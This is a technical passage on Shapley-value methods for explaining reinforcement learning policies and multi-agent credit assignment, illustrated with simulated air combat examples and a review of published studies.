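Rerunning a fight can show how much the left aircraft's turn contributed to a kill, but not what made its policy choose the turn. To find out, an analyst can make the features of that aircraft's observation the players. A coalition is then a set of features whose current values are treated as known, and the Shapley value divides the policy's output among all the features. The AC1 fight policy has 27 inputs, so making each one a player gives about 134 million coalitions.

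Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, noted that earlier studies had run SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, on policies and critics, but that nobody had worked out what the resulting scores meant. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), the same three researchers separate three targets of explanation: behaviour, performance and value estimation. There is no standard way to divide up the field. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* instead sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action.

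### Behaviour, performance and value estimation

Behaviour is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in the current state $s$. Its characteristic function is

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a\mid S)\;\middle|\;S_C=s_C\right]$$

where $S$ is a random state from those the policy visits and $s_C$ stands for the current values of the known features. If the only known feature is a range of 3 km, $v$ is the average probability of the action over all visited states with a range of 3 km. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to the features in $C$ comes closer to the original, measured by the mean squared error of the action probabilities.

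Performance is the return that the agent achieves. In state $s$ the agent acts on the known features alone, using the probabilities above, and in every other state it follows its full policy:

$$v_{\text{performance}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[G_t\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\ \text{only } C \text{ known in } s\right]$$

Value estimation is the return that a critic or an observer expects. Hiding a feature makes this forecast $\hat V$ less precise but doesn't change what the agent does:

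$$v_{\text{estimate}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[\hat V(S)\;\middle|\;S_C=s_C\right]$$

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that passes two road signs. The first has an arrow to the right and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has an arrow to the left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Each action costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, the road to the left would have been just as short. The arrow and the distance get equal scores in every case:

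| Score of the arrow, and also of the distance | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Performance | 0 | 2.5 |
| Value estimation | −0.25 | 0.25 |

With both features hidden, the car has a 50% chance of making the turn it made. Either feature alone identifies the junction and raises the chance to 100%, so they share the credit for the 50-point increase. At the first junction, hiding both features doesn't affect performance, because both roads are equally good. At the second, choosing at random would lower the expected return from 9 to 4. The value estimate starts at 8.5, the average of the two returns, so a sign that reveals the first junction lowers the estimate.

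A feature can also affect only the forecast. In a small gridworld from the 2023 paper, going north is the best action in all four states, so knowing its coordinates doesn't change the agent's behaviour or return. But the return is 8 from the two southern states and 9 from the two northern ones, and the north–south coordinate has a value estimation score of −0.5 in the south. In noughts and crosses, a feature can affect performance but not the forecast. An agent that always draws against a perfect opponent would lose if it overlooked the opponent's marks and failed to block a line of two, so those marks get credit for performance. Their value estimation scores are zero because the forecast is a draw in every state.

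The same could happen with an aircraft that always escapes its pursuer. The aircraft would need the pursuer's bearing to escape, but an analyst who ran SHAP on an accurate critic might find that the bearing scored close to zero.

To explain a turn, the analyst needs the behaviour scores, which work best with action probabilities. Some earlier studies explained the action itself as a number. This makes sense for a change of heading in degrees, but not for AC1's numbered actions, because they have no natural order.

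Performance scores are computed by hiding features in one state only. This may hardly change the return if the aircraft chooses another action a second later, as is also true of replacing a single action. The 2023 paper also describes a global version that hides the features in every state.

Averaging the scores can also mislead. Over all the states a policy visits, each feature's behaviour scores average exactly zero, and so do its value estimation scores. This is because the average of $v(C)$ over those states is the policy's overall average for every coalition $C$, so adding a feature doesn't change it. To rank features over 1,000 fights, an analyst therefore has to average the absolute values or choose particular situations.

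Even a correct score can have several explanations. In a 16-square version of Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found that unopened squares hiding mines had negative performance scores. They guessed that seeing an unopened square made the agent more likely to open it. The performance scores alone couldn't confirm this, so they calculated each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square and found that it was positive.

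### Two ways to hide a feature

A network with 27 inputs needs 27 numbers, so an analyst can't just leave one out. The usual solution is to fill in many different values for the hidden features and average the outputs. Let $f$ be the output to explain and $x$ the current observation. Marginal replacement ignores the known features when it draws the hidden ones:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_C,X_{\bar C})\right]$$

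Conditional replacement draws only values that occur together with the known ones:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_C=x_C\right]$$

Suppose a policy receives the velocities of two aircraft and their closing speed. The aircraft are flying straight at each other at 400 knots each, so the closing speed is 800 knots. If the analyst hides the closing speed, marginal replacement might fill in −100 knots from another moment, when the aircraft were separating. The network has to choose an action for two aircraft that fly towards each other and get farther apart. Conditional replacement always fills in 800 knots, so it doesn't actually hide the closing speed.

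Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the same warning about kinematics and physical constraints, but add that conditional distributions are hard to model with many features. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, treats marginal values as misleading when features depend strongly on each other.

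Marginal methods also differ in how they fill in hidden values. Some take all of them from one recorded observation, and others draw each value separately. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this choice matters even in a simple case. Two inputs are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the output is their product. The average output is 0.5 if the values come from the same observation and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, so the scores add up to 0.5 under the first method and 0.75 under the second.

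### A radar track and a datalink track

In an invented example, an aircraft has two tracks of the same opponent. Its own radar supplies $x_1$, and a wingman sends $x_2$ over a datalink. Each track is 1 if it places the opponent inside the cannon's cone and 0 if not. The two tracks always agree, and half of the time both are 1. The policy reads only the radar track and fires whenever it is 1, so the probability of firing is $f=x_1$. Both tracks are now 1, and the aircraft fires. The Shapley values of the two tracks must add up to the difference between the current firing probability of 1 and the average of 0.5.

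| Known features | none | radar | datalink | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with marginal replacement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $v$ with conditional replacement | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With marginal replacement, the radar track adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and the datalink track never adds anything, so their scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional replacement, whichever track comes first adds 0.5 because it reveals the other one, so each track scores 0.25.

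The aircraft would have fired just the same if the datalink had failed or sent a false track, but someone who asks whether the wingman drove the shot could easily take the second answer to mean that half of the decision came from the datalink. Under this policy, the aircraft would hold its fire if its radar lost the opponent, even with a perfect track from the wingman. The equal scores could wrongly suggest that the datalink is a backup for the radar.

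The conditional scores correctly measure the information in each track. An observer with only the datalink track or only the radar track can predict the shot perfectly, which is useful to an investigator with an incomplete recording. The analyst still needs a game with the aircraft as players to credit the wingman for other help, such as driving the opponent into the cone.

Beechey and colleagues' road-sign example has the same problem. The car follows the arrows and doesn't use the distances, but conditional replacement gives both features a behaviour score of 0.25. They acknowledge that the method implicitly assumes an agent that uses all available information. When they specify that the car chooses at random if there is no arrow, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

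There is still a case for conditional replacement. Three networks that output $x_1$, $x_2$ and the average of the two, respectively, all fire at the same moments as long as the tracks agree, and conditional replacement gives them the same scores. Marginal replacement gives the first network scores of 0.5 and 0, the second 0 and 0.5, and the third 0.25 and 0.25. If the tracks always agree during training, nothing in the training favors one network over another, so these differences may be accidental. They don't matter in ordinary engagements, but they matter a lot to anyone who wants to know what happens when the datalink fails.

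### The dispute over the two rules

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that a feature the model doesn't use should score zero. The null player axiom doesn't guarantee this, because it applies to $v$ rather than to the network. In the conditional game, the datalink track isn't a null player, since knowing it raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1. The problem also occurs with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional replacement also gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

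Their second objection concerns measurements that rarely repeat exactly. If every value in the current observation is unique in the data, any one feature identifies the exact moment, so the first feature to become known gets all the credit and the rest get none. Averaged over all orders, every feature then has the same score, whatever the network does. Flight data come close to this extreme because ranges and bearings are continuous. The analyst can count nearby values as equal, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different scores with different tolerances and found no clear way to choose one.

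Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace hidden features with values from one chosen observation, called the baseline. This method, Baseline Shapley, always gives unused features a score of zero. In air combat, a natural baseline would be the observation from a few seconds before the turn. The scores would then explain why the aircraft turned now and not earlier, and any feature that hadn't changed would score zero. But a mixture of old and new values can also be physically impossible, and Sundararajan and Najmi admit that their method tends to create unrealistic inputs.

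Critics of marginal replacement mainly object that it can create unrealistic inputs. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give an example from census data, where it can create a husband who has never married. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues more generally that baseline and marginal methods overemphasize a model's algebra at the expense of the statistical relationships in the data. Beechey and colleagues add that a guaranteed zero for unused features is less valuable in practice, because many models use all of their features. A network with 27 inputs is unlikely to have a weight of exactly zero on any of them.

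Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) reject both rules in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* and call the choice a catch-22. With marginal replacement, the scores depend on how the model extrapolates to inputs absent from its training data. Slack and colleagues, whom they cite, exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so that the explanations made the models look fair. Conditional replacement avoids such inputs but requires a separate distribution for every set of known features, which for AC1 would mean about 134 million distributions. Researchers usually estimate these with a learned model, as in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

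Better estimates don't help with Kumar and colleagues' other objection, which is that the conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a policy fires only if the opponent is in the cone and also in range. Each condition holds half of the time, independently of the other, and both hold now. The firing probability is 0.25 with nothing known, 0.5 with one condition known and 1 with both. If the analyst lists the datalink track as well, the conditional scores change:

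| | Range | Radar track | Datalink track | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.375 | 0.375 | not listed | 0.75 |
| Three features | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |

Listing a copy of the radar track more than halves the original's score. It also makes range look like the most important feature, although the policy treats the two conditions alike. This affects real observations too, because coordinates, distances and angles repeat much of the same information. The analyst can reduce the problem by treating both tracks as a single player, hidden or revealed together. That restores the score of 0.375, but it can't show which track the policy used.

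### Adding causes

In the radar example, the two tracks agree because both depend on the opponent's position. A false track on the datalink would not change what the radar detects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use this kind of knowledge to fill in hidden features. Their characteristic function is

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_C=x_C)\right]$$

The $do$ means the analyst sets the known features from outside instead of observing them, so other features change only if they depend causally on the known ones. Setting the datalink track to 1 leaves the radar track at its usual average, so the scores are 0.5 and 0, as with marginal replacement.

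Now suppose that the radar finds the opponent only when the wingman's track is used to aim it. Setting the datalink track to 1 then also sets the radar track to 1, and each track's score becomes 0.25. Heskes and colleagues split each score into a direct effect, which comes from changing the input itself, and an indirect effect, which comes from the resulting changes in other features. The radar track's score is entirely direct, and the datalink track's is entirely indirect. The wingman did contribute to the shot this time, even though the network still doesn't read the datalink.

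Frye and colleagues keep conditional replacement but drop the symmetry axiom. They average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the datalink guides the radar, the datalink track always comes first and gets the full 0.5. If the tracks merely share a cause, neither has to come first and the scores remain equal.

| Method | Tracks share a cause (radar, datalink) | Datalink guides the radar (radar, datalink) |
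|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Causal (Heskes and colleagues) | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric (Frye and colleagues) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |

The asymmetric method can change an explanation considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest asymmetric value when they placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as marital status and occupation.

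Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to the analyst's prior knowledge as a significant limitation. Heskes and colleagues object that the asymmetric method gives credit to an unused feature that only shares a cause with a used one, as in the table. They also show that causal links with no strength can affect its scores. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated inputs is 1, each input gets a score of 0.25. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the scores change to 0 and 0.5, although the data and the model are the same. However, the method can work with partial causal knowledge, such as a single known cause, and Frye and colleagues consider a full causal model unattainable for most datasets.

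Another objection is that explanations should not use causes at all. Heskes and colleagues report that Janzing and colleagues distinguish an algorithm's inputs from the quantities they measure. Changing one input of a network leaves the others unchanged, so an explanation of the algorithm itself should use marginal replacement. Heskes and colleagues reply that people look for causes in the world. In their example, a model receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Marginal scores explain a 13°C day the same way in autumn and winter, even though it is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

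Each side is right about a different question. The developer needs to know which inputs the network uses, while a commander asking whether the wingman's report led to the shot needs to know what the report changed. In a simulator, at least, the causal links are known, because the code specifies how it calculates every feature.

Causal replacement can still produce impossible geometry. The velocities determine the closing speed, so if the velocities are known, the method fills in a closing speed that fits them. If only the closing speed is known, the method fills in velocities without taking it into account, and they will usually contradict it. To avoid this, the analyst can make the aircraft's positions and velocities the players and recalculate every input from them. The scores then describe the influence of those positions and velocities rather than of individual inputs.

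### Copying the policy into a readable model

An analyst can score the inputs of an opaque network or train a simpler model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do both in *ReShap*. They run a trained policy for 1,000 episodes, record each state with the action taken, and calculate Shapley values for the features. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the recorded states and actions.

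The Shapley values describe which features mattered but don't influence how the copy is fitted, so a good copy is no evidence that the values are right. An earlier method called SILVER relied on them more, using them to help select the small set of states to which it fitted its copy.

The test closest to flying was LunarLander, a simulated landing with eight inputs, such as position, velocity and angle, and four engine commands. Vertical velocity had the largest average absolute score for all three learning algorithms tested, which is plausible for a landing. Qian and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of states in which the copy and the original chose the same action. For the policy trained with the DQN algorithm, the decision tree copy had a fidelity of 78.0% and the logistic regression copy 73.0%. But when the copies controlled the lander, the tree achieved 45.6% of the original's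 return and the logistic regression 198.4%.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that a copy's mistakes lead it into states the original rarely visits. Fidelity also weights all states equally, though some matter much more than others. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a replacement policy, but a copy that earns almost twice the original's return is not flying the same way.

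Linear regression did worst because it treats action numbers as quantities. It failed almost completely in RoadRunner, a video game with 18 actions. Some perfect matches were meaningless. In both video games, one algorithm's policy repeated a single action throughout, so any copy could reproduce it.

A fidelity of 78% means the tree picks a different action from the network in more than one state in five. Someone reviewing a turn can check whether the tree chose the same turn in the recorded state. Even if it did, the tree may have relied on different inputs from the network, just as a network that uses only the datalink track can fire at the same moments as one that uses only the radar.

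## The cost of exact values and the ways of approximating them

Every extra player doubles the number of coalitions. Four aircraft form 16, ten form 1,024, and 40 features form about 1.1 trillion. At a million coalitions per second, explaining a single observation with 40 features would take almost 13 days.

Teams of aircraft form far fewer coalitions, but each coalition needs many rollouts because a single rollout is weak evidence of a win probability. At 1,000 rollouts per coalition, a team of four aircraft needs 16,000 rollouts and a team of ten needs just over a million. If a rollout takes one second on one processor core, the team of four takes about four and a half hours and the team of ten about twelve days. The rollouts are independent, so a 64-core machine would reduce these times to about four minutes and four and a half hours.

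### Why noise is the main expense for small teams

The right number of engagements depends on how much error the analyst can accept. If a coalition wins with probability $p$, its win rate over $m$ rollouts has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. This is largest for evenly matched fights, where 1,000 rollouts give a standard error of 0.016. A Shapley value combines the win rates of all the coalitions, so some of the errors cancel. With $m$ independent rollouts for each coalition of $n$ aircraft, the standard error of a score is at most

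$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2mn^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}}$$

With four aircraft and 1,000 rollouts per coalition, the sampling error is about 0.009. If an error of 0.02 is acceptable, 209 rollouts per coalition are enough, or about 3,300 in all. Nearly all of these rollouts are needed to average out noise, since a simulator with no randomness would give the exact answer in 16.

### Sampling the joining orders

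Larger teams have too many coalitions to run them all, but an analyst can estimate an aircraft's score from a random sample:

1. Put all the aircraft in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. Take the aircraft ahead of aircraft $i$ as the coalition $C$.
3. Run one rollout with $C$ and another with $C\cup\{i\}$, while the remaining aircraft follow the reference policy.
4. Subtract the first result from the second.
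5. Repeat this $M$ times and average the differences.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is the true Shapley value. This is because a random order puts exactly the members of $C$ ahead of aircraft $i$ with probability equal to the weight of $C$ in the Shapley formula, and the difference between the two rollouts equals the marginal contribution on average. The estimate is unbiased even for $M=1$, although a single sample is very noisy.

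Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) note in *SHAQ* that an analyst can also draw coalitions directly with these weights. The weights are highest for the smallest and largest coalitions, although the paper describes them as bell-shaped. With ten aircraft, the empty coalition and the coalition of all nine teammates each have a weight of 1/10, while any particular group of four teammates has 1/1,260.

The standard error of the estimate is $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The variance $\sigma^2$ has two parts. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the win probabilities with and without the aircraft, then

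$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\right]}_{\text{luck in the fights}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\left[p_1-p_0\right]}_{\text{differences between coalitions}}$$

When each side wins half the time, with or without the aircraft, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A standard error of 0.02 then takes $0.5/0.02^2$ = 1,250 pairs of independent rollouts, and one of 0.01 takes 5,000.

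Luck usually accounts for most of the variance in a score. In the three-aircraft example with a scripted pilot, it accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the shooter's score. With deletion, it still accounts for three quarters, even though the shooter's contribution ranges from 0.30 to 0.90 depending on its teammates.

One random order can also provide a sample for every aircraft. The analyst runs one rollout with the all-reference team, then adds the aircraft one by one in that order and runs another rollout after each addition, for a total of $n+1$. The table compares this method with running every coalition equally often. The comparison assumes independent rollouts, a standard error of 0.02 for every score, and coalitions that all win about half the time.

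| Aircraft | Coalitions | Rollouts if every coalition runs | Rollouts with sampled orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3,300 | 6,250 |
| 7 | 128 | 8,300 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 29,700 | 13,750 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 7.3 million | 26,250 |

For up to about seven aircraft, sampling takes more computation than running every coalition. Heuillet and colleagues' ten-hour computation for five agents used 10,000 episodes, enough to run each of the 32 coalitions about 312 times.

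### Shared seeds and reversed orders

An analyst can reduce the noise by matching the random numbers of both rollouts in a pair, as in a replay of a recorded engagement. Luck that affects both fights equally cancels when the analyst subtracts one result from the other:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_1-X_0)=\operatorname{Var}(X_1)+\operatorname{Var}(X_0)-2\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_0)$$

Suppose an aircraft raises a coalition's win probability from 50% to 60%. With independent rollouts, the difference in outcome within a pair has a variance of 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, so a standard error of 0.02 requires 1,225 pairs. With matched fights, the best case is that the aircraft turns a defeat into a victory in 10% of them and never does the reverse. The variance is then 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, and the same standard error requires only 225 pairs.

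The savings from shared seeds shrink as the two fights diverge, so they are larger when the analyst changes a single turn late in an engagement than when an aircraft is missing from the start.

Another kind of pairing uses each random order together with its reverse, so an aircraft that joins early in one joins late in the other. This reduces the variance caused by differences between coalitions. With deletion, the shooter adds 0.30 in the order shooter, sensor, decoy and 0.90 in the reverse order, an average of 0.60. The other two pairs average 0.60 and 0.55, so all three averages are close to the true score of 0.583. Pairing removes nearly all of the variance between coalitions, but that was only a quarter of the total variance, and less than 1% with the scripted pilot. Reversed orders are most useful when the simulator has little randomness or when aircraft duplicate each other.

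### Replacing rollouts with a critic

A critic gives its estimate in one pass through a neural network, which is much faster than a rollout. This speed lets several training methods calculate credits at every time step.

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains a network for each agent to estimate that agent's marginal contribution directly. The network takes the state and the list of actions as input, with zeros in place of absent agents' actions. The method averages the estimates over a few sampled coalitions, though in two of the three test environments it used only one coalition.

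Nobody knows the correct marginal contributions during training, so the method uses the efficiency axiom instead. It fits the sum of all the agents' credits to the team's reward plus the discounted sum of credits at the next step. Any division with the right sum fits equally well. In the pincer, credits of 0.225 and 0.275 fit no better than 0.40 and 0.10, because both pairs add up to 0.50. The training data also include only rewards earned by the full team, so they don't show what a smaller team would have achieved.

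The 2019 study reports as evidence of fairness that predators closer to the prey got more credit. The correlation between credit and the inverse of distance was 0.32 over 1,000 samples, compared with 0.13 or less for the other methods. The correlation is modest, and distance is a doubtful standard for judging credit because a predator can help from far away by blocking an escape route.

*STAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to tasks where the only reward comes at the end of an episode. One network relates each agent's current state and action to its earlier ones. A second network combines information from the agents, using a mask to leave out those outside the coalition. Training fits the sum of the credits over all agents and time steps to the final return. With three aircraft and 300 time steps, there are 900 credits, and only their sum is compared with the return.

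The mask, at least in the published formula, would still let an absent agent influence the result. It sets the agent's score to zero before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, and the softmax gives a score of zero a positive weight.

In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary critic on the observations and actions of the whole team. To value a coalition, they replace the absent agents' actions with zeros and measure the change in the critic's estimate. The critic was trained only on real actions, so it has to extrapolate to an agent with no action.

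Li and colleagues' method draws five random subsets per agent at each time step, which they admit may slightly violate efficiency and symmetry. They chose five based on win rates in the strategy game StarCraft II, not by comparing the credits with exact values. On the hardest map, their teams won 20% of battles, while no other method exceeded 5%. On another map, their teams won 60% and the best competitor won 90%. They think their method did worse there because every unit mainly had to attack the same dangerous enemy, which left less room for cooperation.

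### Good training credits that make poor explanations

*SHAQ* shows that credits can be useful for training without explaining what each agent contributed. Wang and colleagues define a coalition's value as the best return its members could achieve, and derive that agents who all act optimally should get equal credit, whatever their roles. If the shooter, sensor and decoy all flew optimally, each would get 0.30 of the 0.90. The same rule would give an equal share to a straggler that could not affect the fight, although the null player axiom gives it zero.

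In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) deliberately make credit more equal than Shapley values alone would. They divide half of the team's value equally among the agents and the other half according to their Shapley values. Their central critic estimates the value of coalitions using actions stored from earlier episodes.

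| Three-aircraft example with deletion | Shooter | Sensor | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.583 | 0.183 | 0.133 |
| Half equal, half Shapley | 0.442 | 0.242 | 0.217 |
| Equal credit | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Apart from rounding, every row adds up to 0.90, so checking the total can't reveal which row is the Shapley value.

Teams trained with the mixed credits performed best on 21 tasks, mostly with simulated robots. In three of these tasks, Ding and colleagues also tried fully shared credits and purely individual ones, and both gave worse results. Good training results are therefore no evidence of accurate Shapley values, because the most successful credits departed from them by design. The comparison doesn't prove that exact Shapley values would train worse than the mixture, since the individual credits were learned estimates.

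### What a convex game requires

Much of the theory behind these training methods assumes a convex game, in which any two coalitions $C$ and $D$ satisfy

$$v(C\cup D)+v(C\cap D)\;\ge\; v(C)+v(D)$$

In a convex game, a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. The Shapley value then belongs to the core, the set of divisions that give every group at least as much as it could earn alone, so no group would gain by leaving. The training methods are based on the argument that, given this property, agents who pursue their own credits will also achieve the best result for the team.

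Redundant aircraft break the condition because the second one adds less than the first. For the two AC2s that fire together, a division in the core would have to give each aircraft at least 0.85, which is impossible because the total is only 0.9775.

Ding and colleagues state the full condition, but the two papers by Wang and colleagues require only superadditivity, which doesn't guarantee a core. Suppose that single aircraft never win, any two of three aircraft win 80% of the time, and all three together always win. This example is superadditive, but a core would require each pair to have a combined share of at least 0.80. Adding up the three pairs counts every aircraft twice, so the shares would have to total at least 1.20, which is more than the 1.00 available.

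The mixture of equal and Shapley credits can also fall outside the core of a convex game, contrary to a theorem in Ding and colleagues' paper. If one aircraft always wins on its own and a second adds nothing, an even mixture gives the first 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, less than the 1 it could get without its teammate.

An analyst can still calculate Shapley values for redundant aircraft. The only guarantee that no longer holds is that no group would do better alone. This hardly matters in an explanation because the aircraft can't leave their team.

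### Checking learned credits against exact values

Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2024), in *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested learned credits directly. They used the Shapley Q-value method to train three predators to chase one prey. For the test, they removed the randomness from the prey's movements, so eight rollouts, one per coalition, gave the exact Shapley values from any state.

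Ruggeri and colleagues compared scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same proportions. Over 1,000 episodes, the learned credits were only slightly closer to the exact values than random numbers were, and sampling more coalitions did not noticeably help. They attribute this to imperfect training and to the discount factor, since the exact values used undiscounted rewards. The two calculations also differed in how they represented an absent predator, which braked in the rollouts but had a row of zeros as its action in the network.

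Their own method adapts Heuillet and colleagues' algorithm to single states. Every rollout starts from the state of interest, the two rollouts in a pair share a random seed, and coalitions are sampled according to the Shapley weights. The method was consistently more accurate than the learned credits, and it improved as the number of sampled coalitions per predator rose from one to four. The study plots the similarity but does not report the error in units of reward.

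The accuracy test doesn't measure any time saved. In theory, the number of rollouts grows with the number of samples instead of doubling with every agent, but this helps only for larger teams. With four samples for each of the three predators, the method runs 24 rollouts to approximate values that eight rollouts give exactly. The test also can't show how much the shared seeds help, because the environment had no randomness left.

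Absent agents do nothing for the rest of the episode, so a score covers everything an agent does from the chosen state onwards, not just its next action. In one chase, the scores of the two predators closest to the prey dropped sharply just before the catch. By then, either could have caught the prey without the other.

Ruggeri and colleagues also averaged the scores over whole episodes in a simulated mobile network, where three antennas served 4, 8 and 16 users. The averages had a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the antennas' shares of the users, compared with 0.88 if all three had received equal credit. This is good evidence that the averages are accurate in a simple case where the right answer is fairly obvious.

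### Learning to score features

Sampling also works for features, but the analyst has to start again for every observation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train networks once and reuse them for every state. Their method, FastSVERL, covers all three targets of feature explanations. To explain behaviour, it uses two networks:

1. The first network receives a state in which a special value replaces the hidden features. It learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Because it can't recover the hidden information, its best prediction is the average probability given the known features, which is $v(C)$.
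2. The second network receives the complete state and outputs a score for every feature. Training makes the scores of any set of features add up as closely as possible to the change in $v$ when those features become known.

The second network minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_C\left[\Big(v(C)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Big)^2\right]$$

The method draws a set $C$ with probability proportional to $1/\left[\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)\right]$. The exact solution is then the Shapley value, provided the scores add up to the full change in $v$. The method enforces this total afterwards by spreading any difference equally over the features. After training, a single pass through the second network explains a new state. Explaining performance requires another network to estimate the returns.

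Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy in a small version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared errors for the performance scores and the two characteristic functions behind them fell below 0.01. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is large for an action probability, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee precise scores.

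Training also converged in versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, after about two million updates for the two networks together. Adding features hardly changed the number of updates, even though 36 features form almost 69 billion coalitions. But nobody can calculate the exact scores for games of this size. The final training losses show only that the second network fits the first one well, and any errors in the first network carry over to the second.

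One way to avoid those errors is to drop the first network. To estimate $v(C)$ each time during training, the method draws one state that shares the known features and uses the policy's output there. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as using exact values of $v$. It would be harder with flight data, where feature values rarely repeat exactly. Beechey and Şimşek say continuous states are a challenge for the whole method because recorded experience covers them only sparsely.

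The networks also become outdated when the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek trained a policy and its explanation networks side by side and varied how often they updated the explanations. When the policy improved quickly, the errors rose sharply with one or two explanation updates per policy update but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. Reusing data from older policies also made the estimates less accurate, and reweighting the data only partly corrected this.

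A frozen policy's explanation can become invalid because the behaviour scores depend on averages over the states that the team visits. If an analyst retrains the commander in the two-dimensional air combat system, the aircraft will enter different situations, and the correct scores for the fight policy can change even though its network has not.

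## Explanation methods tried on air combat agents

Most research groups could compute exact Shapley values for a team of three or four aircraft, which takes only a few thousand rollouts. But researchers have mostly explained air combat agents in other ways. The studies that do report Shapley values divide credit among an aircraft's inputs and don't measure how much each aircraft contributed.

### A review of methods for air combat teams

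The work closest to this subject is *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, by Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025). They review explanation methods for teams of learned agents and adapt several to different air combat scenarios. They aim to link the learned tactics to reasoning that people can follow, for use in military planning and training. The abstract doesn't name the methods or mention Shapley values, so it doesn't show whether anyone has calculated them for these aircraft.

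Related work by Selmonaj and Antonucci won a best paper award at a NATO symposium, according to SUPSI, the Swiss university that conducted the research. The award suggests that military audiences want such explanations, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful.

Three months after the review, Selmonaj and colleagues published the Intended Cooperation Values, but tested them on other games rather than in the group's air combat simulator.

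### Splitting an action's value by type of reward

The best documented alternative is reward decomposition, which explains an action by the kinds of reward the agent's networks predict for it. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues applied it to an air combat agent in *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023). The same group extended the method from single decisions to whole regions of a fight in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (2024).

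The 2024 study used one learned aircraft against one opponent, in two dimensions. At each step the agent could speed up, slow down, turn left or right, combine a turn with a change of speed, or do nothing, which makes nine actions. Its reward had three parts:

- Aim, with a weight of 0.4, is highest when the aircraft points straight at its opponent.
- Position, also with a weight of 0.4, is highest when the aircraft is directly behind its opponent.
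- Distance, with a weight of 0.2, depends on whether the opponent is close enough to shoot at but not dangerously close.

Most learning algorithms see only the sum of these parts. Saldiran and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each one. If $r_c$ is the reward from part $c$, its network estimates

$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, r_{c,t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

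on the assumption that the aircraft follows its usual policy after action $a$. The agent adds up the three forecasts and takes the action with the highest total:

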